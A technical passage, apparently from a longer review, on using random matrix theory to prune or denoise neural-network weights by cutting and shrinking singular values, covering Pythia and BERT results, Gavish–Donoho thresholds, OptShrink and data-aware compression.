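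For the second result, they deleted directions according to the variance of the activations instead of the singular values. The lowest-variance directions were unimportant when removed before fine-tuning, but more important than three of the higher-variance groups when removed afterwards. The same contrast appears when directions are chosen differently, as one would expect if repair explains much of it. Low-variance directions can also matter, so the later layers must be sensitive to some of them.

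A swap would test directly where the fine-tuned knowledge is:

1. Subtract the pretrained matrix from the fine-tuned one to get the update ΔW.
2. Find the input directions that belong to the smallest decile of the fine-tuned matrix.
3. Remove ΔW along those directions only, which restores the pretrained weights there and leaves everything else fine-tuned.
4. Measure the accuracy, and compare it with the result for a random tenth of the input directions.

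If accuracy falls much further than in the random comparison, fine-tuning stored something important in the smallest decile. If accuracy stays the same, what pretraining had already stored there is enough for the fine-tuned model.

The effect of deleting small singular values also depends on the task. In BERT's key matrices, the singular vectors for the small singular values looked non-random. Deleting those values did not lower accuracy on BoolQ, but it did on WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. These key matrices are square, so this is evidence for the first claim, that the lower part of the bulk can hold learned information.

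### The dispute over pruning

Staats and colleagues use the fine-tuning result to reconcile two earlier studies. Hsu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned their models before pruning them and found the small singular values critical. Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed small singular values without further fine-tuning and found that performance could improve. On this account, the small singular values were important only in the first study, because fine-tuning had made them important.

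That explanation conflicts with the Pythia results, where the smallest decile of singular values in the up- and down-projections mattered without any fine-tuning. The studies also cut different sets of matrices. Sharma and colleagues reduced selected matrices in selected layers, often with no loss in performance until well over 90% of the components were gone, while Staats and colleagues cut every matrix of a type at once. A model may tolerate a deep cut in one well-chosen matrix but fail after a shallow cut in every matrix of a type.

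Newer work on fine-tuning suggests, by contrast, that most of the useful changes lie outside the smallest singular values. *Shortcuts in the Tail* computes the singular values of the weight update ΔW instead of the full matrix and deletes the smallest ones. Across three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four classification benchmarks, this lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. It also made the models rely less on shortcuts, which are cues that usually go with the right answer but fail for some groups of examples. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the accuracy gap caused by such cues shrank by a factor of up to five.

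So the part of the update needed for the task was concentrated in the update's largest singular directions. This is compatible with the results of Staats and colleagues, because a direction with a large singular value in ΔW can have a small one in W. Measuring how much the top singular directions of ΔW overlap with those in the smallest decile of W's singular values would show whether this happens.

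*Pay Attention to Small Weights* (Zhou et al., 2025) reports that models generalize better when fine-tuning preserves the weights with large magnitudes. That result concerns individual weights, and small weights are not the same as small singular values. A component of strength 5 spread evenly over a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix changes each entry by only 0.0024, about an eighth of the noise level in the running example, yet it produces the largest singular value.

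Staats and colleagues warn that pruning small singular values could also undo alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, because alignment is a form of fine-tuning. This is an extrapolation, since their fine-tuning experiments used BERT on classification tasks. Testing it would require pruning an aligned chat model and measuring its refusals of harmful requests separately from its general ability, because its average benchmark score could stay high even if it stopped refusing.

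## Denoising weights by cutting and shrinking singular values

If W is a sum of signal and noise, we can try to remove the noise by keeping the singular values above the edge of the bulk and setting the rest to zero. The result is still fairly far from the signal, because noise also raises the remaining singular values and tilts their singular vectors. Better rules either use a higher cutoff or lower the remaining values, and random matrix theory gives exact formulas for both.

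These formulas give the matrix closest to the signal, but a network does not necessarily work better with that matrix, and results from real networks are mixed.

### When deleting a component beats keeping it

Suppose the signal contains a component θuvᵀ, which produces an outlier ν with singular vectors ũ and ṽ. A filter keeps these vectors but can replace ν with another value w. The squared error, summed over all entries, is

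‖θuvᵀ − wũṽᵀ‖² = θ² + w² − 2wθab,

where a and b are the overlaps between the true and measured vectors on the output and input sides. Deleting the component (w = 0) leaves an error of θ², and keeping it unchanged means w = ν.

In the 4,096 by 1,024 example with σ = 0.02, a component with θ = 1.5 produces an outlier at 2.14, with a² = 0.50 and b² = 0.73. The squared error is 2.25 if the component is deleted and 2.94 if it is kept at 2.14. Deleting it therefore brings the filtered matrix closer to the signal, even though the outlier is far above the noise edge at 1.92 and would pass a significance test.

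Components barely above the edge are worse to keep. Their measured singular vectors have almost no overlap with the true ones, so keeping one adds a nearly unrelated matrix of strength 1.92 and raises the error from 0.82 to 4.51.

### The optimal hard threshold

A hard threshold keeps every singular value above a cutoff unchanged and sets the rest to zero. By the error formula, keeping a component helps only if ν is less than 2θab. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, worked out where this happens. In the notation used here, the best cutoff is

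τ = σ√n × √[2(q + 1) + 8q / (q + 1 + √(q² + 14q + 1))].

For a square matrix, this threshold is 4/√3 ≈ 2.309 times σ√n, while the edge is at 2 times σ√n. For the 4:1 example, the threshold is 1.758 × 1.28 ≈ 2.25, which corresponds to a signal strength of about 1.67. A hard threshold should therefore delete components with strengths between 0.905 and 1.67, even though they are detectable.

If σ is unknown, the cutoff can be computed from the median singular value. It is 2.858 times the median for a square matrix and about 1.84 times for a 4:1 matrix. These multiples apply when the learned components are too few to move the median much.

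Gavish and Donoho proved that, for large matrices with low-rank signals, no other hard threshold does better than this one. It also does at least as well as keeping exactly as many components as the signal's true rank, with their singular values unchanged.

### Recovering the strength of the signal

Instead of choosing between keeping and deleting, we can correct the singular value. Solving the outlier formula for θ gives

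θ² = ½ [ν² − σ²(n + m) + √((ν² − σ²(n + m))² − 4σ⁴nm)].

For ν = 2.144, ν² is 4.596 and σ²(n + m) is 2.048, so the difference is 2.548. The square root term is 1.952. Half the sum of the difference and this term is θ² = 2.25, which gives the correct value, θ = 1.5.

The 2022 preprint by Staats and colleagues omits the factor ½ under the root in this formula. Nishikawa and colleagues include the factor, which follows directly from the outlier formula. Leaving it out multiplies every result by √2, or about 1.41. The outlier at 2.144 would move only to 2.12, and any outlier above about 2.16 would move up instead of down. The omission is probably a misprint, because the preprint describes a downward shift that is small for the largest values, and only the correct formula produces that shift.

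The units of σ can also cause errors. Both papers call σ the standard deviation of the noise entries, but their formulas put the upper edge at σ(1 + √q), which is correct only if σ is √n times that standard deviation. In the example, σ would have to be 1.28 instead of 0.02.

### Why the best value is below the signal strength

Setting w to θ corrects the inflation but not the tilt. The error formula is a quadratic in w, and its minimum is at

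w = θab.

In the example, this is 1.5 × 0.71 × 0.86 ≈ 0.91. The filter can only scale the measured component ũṽᵀ, which points partly in the wrong direction. Increasing w adds more of the true component but also more of the error, and beyond 0.91 the added error outweighs the gain. At w = 0.91 the squared error is 1.42, compared with 1.77 at w = 1.5.

Gavish and Donoho (2014), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values*, express the same value through quantities that we can observe:

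w = (1/ν) √[(ν² − σ²(n + m))² − 4σ⁴nm] for ν above the edge, and zero otherwise.

For a square matrix, this simplifies to √(ν² − 4nσ²). The table shows the rule applied to signals of different strengths in the 4,096 by 1,024 example.

| Signal strength θ | Observed ν | Best value w | Error if kept at ν | Error if deleted | Error at w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.928 | 0.17 | 4.06 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
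| 1.2 | 1.988 | 0.49 | 3.45 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| 1.5 | 2.144 | 0.91 | 2.94 | 2.25 | 1.42 |
| 2.0 | 2.493 | 1.54 | 2.55 | 4.00 | 1.64 |
| 5.0 | 5.203 | 4.80 | 2.13 | 25.00 | 1.97 |

Shrinkage matters most for components with strengths between about 1.2 and 2. Filtering can recover little of the weaker components, and stronger ones need little correction.

Soft thresholding, another common rule, subtracts the same amount from every singular value and sets negative results to zero. It handles weak components reasonably well but shrinks strong ones far too much. The next table gives the largest error a single component can cause under each rule.

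| Rule | Square matrix, in units of nσ² | 4,096 by 1,024 example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal shrinkage | 2 | 2.05 |
| Optimal hard threshold | 3 | 2.77 |
| True number of components, kept at ν | 5 | 4.51 |
| Soft thresholding by the edge | 6 | 5.73 |

The best value also depends on how we measure error. Squared error is the sum of the squared singular values of the error matrix, the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values themselves, and the operator norm is the largest one. For an observed singular value of 2.14, the best value is 0.91 for squared error and 0.36 for the nuclear norm.

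For the operator norm, Gavish and Donoho proposed w = θ. Leeb (2020), in *Optimal singular value shrinkage for operator norm loss*, showed that this is optimal only for square matrices. In general, the optimal w is θ times the ratio of the smaller of the two overlaps to the larger. In the example, this gives 1.24 instead of 1.5 and lowers the operator norm of the error from 1.10 to 1.06. The best denoised matrix therefore depends on which norm is used to measure the error, even when the noise model and σ are known exactly.

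### OptShrink

The shrinkage formula above assumes MP noise. Nadakuditi (2013), in *OptShrink*, removed this assumption by estimating the noise spectrum from the matrix itself. The method uses the averages L(ν) and R(ν) from the derivation of the BBP threshold, whose product D(ν) equals 1/θ² at an outlier:

1. Choose the number r of components to keep.
2. Set aside the r largest singular values and treat the others as the noise spectrum.
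3. For each of the r outliers, compute L(ν) and R(ν) from the remaining singular values and multiply them to get D(ν).
4. Compute the slope D′(ν), which also has an explicit formula in terms of the remaining singular values.
5. Replace ν with w = −2D(ν)/D′(ν), and set the remaining singular values to zero.

The expression in step 5 equals θ × dν/dθ. The slope dν/dθ is ab, so this is the same θab as before. Near the threshold the slope is close to zero, so strengthening the signal hardly moves the outlier. In the first table, raising θ from 1.0 to 1.2 raises ν by only 0.06.

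OptShrink works without a value for σ or a fitted curve, so it can handle noise whose bulk is wider or differently shaped than the MP law predicts. But it assumes that the singular vectors of the noise are randomly oriented relative to those of the signal.

The estimated share of a component's squared size that the filter fails to recover is 1 − w²D(ν). For the example outlier, this is 1 − 0.829/2.25, or about 63%, even with the best filter of this type. This matters when interpreting the outlier's singular vectors.

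The user still has to supply r, but a value that is slightly too high adds little error. OptShrink would shrink a noise singular value of 1.93 to about 0.19, whereas plain truncation would keep it at 1.93. In Nadakuditi's simulations with 400 by 400 matrices that contained one component, overestimating r increased the error much less with OptShrink than with plain truncation, although an ideal choice of weights would have done better.

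If r is much too low, learned components end up in the noise estimate. This is hard to avoid in large language models, whose spectra often have no clear edge. OptShrink also keeps only the largest singular values. Nadakuditi notes that if the noise spectrum consists of two separate bands, components in the middle can be more informative than those at the top. OptShrink would also delete an outlier below the bulk, like those in Pythia's up- and down-projections, as noise.

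### A noise filter for image classifiers

Staats and colleagues tested whether correcting singular values improves a network. Their filter works on one layer at a time:

1. Fit the MP law to the bulk to get σ and the upper edge.
2. Rank the singular values by size.
3. Replace each value above the edge with its estimated signal strength θ, but keep its original rank.
4. Set singular values to zero in order of rank, starting with the smallest.

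The ranks matter because a shifted value can fall inside the bulk. The outlier at 2.14 moves to 1.5, below many noise singular values, so a filter that re-sorted the list after the shift would delete the outlier before those noise values.

The MP edge determines which values to shift, but not how many to delete. Staats and colleagues chose that number based on accuracy on 2,000 validation images, working from the last hidden layer back to the first. In the first two layers of MLP1024, they also compared the filter with plain deletion and kept whichever did better on the validation images. They measured final accuracy on the other 8,000 images.

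For networks trained with shuffled labels, the combined filter raised test accuracy by about 1% on average at 20% label noise and by several percent at higher noise levels, with a maximum gain of 6%. This recovers only part of the accuracy lost to label noise, which is about 16 points for MLP1024 at 40% noise.

The filter shrinks weak outliers more than strong ones, lowering a singular value of 2.14 by 30% and one of 5.2 by only 4%. Making the weights smaller overall cannot explain the gain, because multiplying a whole weight matrix by a positive constant never changes the predicted class in a ReLU network without biases. In these networks, the weaker outliers may hold more of the memorized labels. The experiment doesn't show that the exact formula is needed, since another rule that shrinks weak outliers more than strong ones might work just as well.

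VGG19, trained on ordinary ImageNet labels, did not benefit. Shifting the singular values of its last layers could lower its accuracy. Filtering its first two layers raised validation accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, or about six images out of 2,000, but did not improve test accuracy. Since the researchers had chosen the filter by its validation accuracy, a gain this small could easily be chance.

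The filter uses θ rather than the smaller value θab, so it doesn't minimize the squared error of the weights either. Comparing the two values on the same networks would show whether weights closer to the presumed signal make a network more accurate.

### Does the method for estimating σ matter?

Every cutoff depends on σ, and BEMA and Gaussian broadening can give noticeably different numbers of outliers. Nishikawa and colleagues asked which method gives the better low-rank matrix. The true signal is unknown, so they used the spiked model's overlap formula to estimate how well each surviving singular vector matches it. Their score is the average squared overlap, weighted by each singular value's distance from the cutoff.

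In simulations with two components, the formula matched the true squared overlaps to within about 0.001, even for 100 by 200 matrices. On trained networks, the two methods got nearly the same scores.

| Layer, trained on CIFAR-10 | Components kept: BEMA / broadening | Score: BEMA / broadening |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, first layer | 226 / 260 | 0.969 / 0.971 |
| Fully connected network, second layer | 95 / 112 | 0.920 / 0.929 |
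| LeNet, fully connected layer | 138 / 117 | 0.963 / 0.960 |
| AlexNet, third convolutional layer | 85 / 89 | 0.903 / 0.906 |

The score was likely to come out this way because the two methods differ on components close to the cutoff, and the weighting gives those components almost no influence. The formula also measures overlap on the shorter side of the matrix, where noise tilts the vectors less. In the running example, it would give 0.73 for the outlier at 2.14, although the squared overlap on the longer side is 0.50.

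Accuracy is the more convincing comparison. After Nishikawa and colleagues truncated every layer of a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, it scored 76.3% with either estimator. Picking the higher-scoring estimator for each layer gave 76.4% with a compression of 69.2%, so the choice between the two hardly matters for this network. A competing algorithm that learns the rank of each layer reached 72.6% with a compression of 32.0%.

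They chose a Tracy–Widom cutoff over the optimal hard threshold, reasoning that noise in a finite matrix might pass for signal. But the hard threshold is stricter. In the 4,096 by 1,024 example, it is 2.25, while their cutoff would be about 1.92. The Tracy–Widom cutoff is used to test whether a component exists, and the hard threshold to decide whether keeping it unchanged reduces the error.

In one of their experiments, the cut did harm. Only a few singular values of the first layer lay outside the bulk in a digit classifier apparently trained with batches of 256 instead of 64. Removing the values inside the bulk lowered test accuracy from 98.3% to 94.2%. The score for the surviving components was also lower, at 0.829 compared with 0.950 for the smaller batches, so it gave some warning, but it doesn't measure what the deleted part was doing.

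A better model of the bulk can also change the cutoff. *Weight matrices compression based on PDB model in deep neural networks* replaces the single noise bulk with a "Population Double Bulk". It reports that this model fits the eigenvalues of trained weight matrices better and gives compressed matrices of lower rank with the same test performance.

Storing s components of an n by m matrix as two thin matrices takes s(n + m) numbers instead of nm, so it saves memory only if s is below nm/(n + m). For the 4,096 by 1,024 example, that limit is about 819 components. For the first layer in the table, which is 3,072 by 1,024, keeping 226 components takes 29% of the original storage and keeping 260 takes 34%.

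### Error in the weights and error in the output

All these rules minimize an error in the weights, but a network's performance depends on its layers' outputs. The error in the weights and the error in the outputs can differ for two reasons.

The first is that the network may depend on the noise. Nadakuditi distinguishes the representation problem, where we want a low-rank matrix close to the measured one and plain truncation is optimal, from the denoising problem, where we want a matrix close to the hidden signal and shrinkage is better. Shrinking the singular value from 2.14 to 0.91 moves the component closer to the signal but further from the matrix that the other layers trained alongside.

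Denoising should therefore improve performance when the discarded part is harmful, as with memorized wrong labels, and worsen it when later layers have adapted to the noise, as in the partly frozen network of Staats and colleagues. The results for shuffled labels and for VGG19 are at least consistent with this.

The second reason is that the squared error of the weights treats all input directions as equally important. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x. The mean squared error of the output is then

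‖(W_signal − Ŵ) C^(1/2)‖²,

where Ŵ is the filtered matrix. Minimizing this for a single component gives

w = θa × (vᵀCṽ)/(ṽᵀCṽ).

If the inputs vary equally in all directions, this is again θab. If they instead have variance 1 in every direction except the true input direction v, the best replacement for the same observed value of 2.14 depends heavily on the variance along v.

| Input variance along v | Best value for the output |
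|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.24 |

In the first case, the layer rarely receives input along v, so the component mostly passes on noise from other directions. In the last case, nearly all the input that reaches the component comes from the true direction, so it is better to keep more of the component. W has the same singular values in all three cases, so no rule based on singular values alone can distinguish them.

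### Choosing components with the data

Data-aware compression uses the same idea to approximate the trained layer itself. The basic procedure is short:

1. Run sample inputs through the network and compute C for the layer.
2. Find a matrix S with SSᵀ = C.
3. Compute the singular values of WS instead of W.
4. Keep the largest r of them.
5. Multiply the result by the inverse of S to return to the original inputs.

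For a given rank, this gives the smallest possible mean squared change in the layer's output on the sample. It can keep a component that a cut based only on the weights would delete, such as the one with the smallest singular value in the earlier example with uneven inputs.

Step 5 is numerically unstable if the inputs hardly vary in some directions, because S then has singular values close to zero. One remedy is to drop those directions. *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) projects the weights onto the subspace where the data and the weights interact. Most of the learned weight matrices in the paper appear to have full rank, but the projection reveals a low-rank structure while preserving what the layer computes. A layer with a full-rank weight matrix therefore doesn't necessarily use all of its directions.

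The sample has to represent the inputs the network will later receive. A direction that matters only for text in a rare language may have almost no variance in a sample of English text, so the method would delete it without any visible error. A weight-only rule avoids this bias, but it uses no information about which directions matter.

The change in a layer's output is only a proxy for the change in the final loss. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, deleting the component νuvᵀ changes the loss by about −ν(uᵀGv). This estimate accounts for the later layers, but it is accurate only for small changes. At the end of training, the average gradient is close to zero, so the curvature of the loss determines most of the change in loss.

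An MP edge computed for W does not apply to WS. If W is a pure-noise matrix of the example's size, and the inputs have variance 100 along one coordinate and variance 1 along the others, multiplying by S stretches one column from length 1.28 to 12.8. This produces a singular value near 12.8, even though W contains no learned structure. To test whether an outlier of WS reflects learning, we have to compare it with the singular values of random matrices multiplied by the same S.

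### When an MP cutoff is still useful

An MP cutoff is most useful when only the weights are available and the bulk of the singular values closely follows the MP law, with a few outliers clearly above the bulk. It needs no data and takes one decomposition per matrix. For estimating the signal, optimal shrinkage or OptShrink is a better choice than the plain cut, since either adds almost no computation once the singular values are known.

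The edge is also a reasonable starting point when searching for a cutoff. With labelled validation data, one can try several cutoffs around it and keep the best, as Staats and colleagues did for networks trained with noisy labels. The gain should be measured on data that were not used to choose the cutoff.

We can use the edge to help decide where to prune, provided the network is retrained afterwards. In Berlyand and colleagues' experiments on ViT-B/16, pruning below the edge beat magnitude pruning, but the network was still less accurate after fine-tuning than before pruning.

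An MP cutoff is a poor choice for a transformer's feedforward matrices unless someone has checked the smallest singular values. Pythia depends on these values, and every filter described here that uses only the weights deletes them, either first or along with the rest of the bulk.
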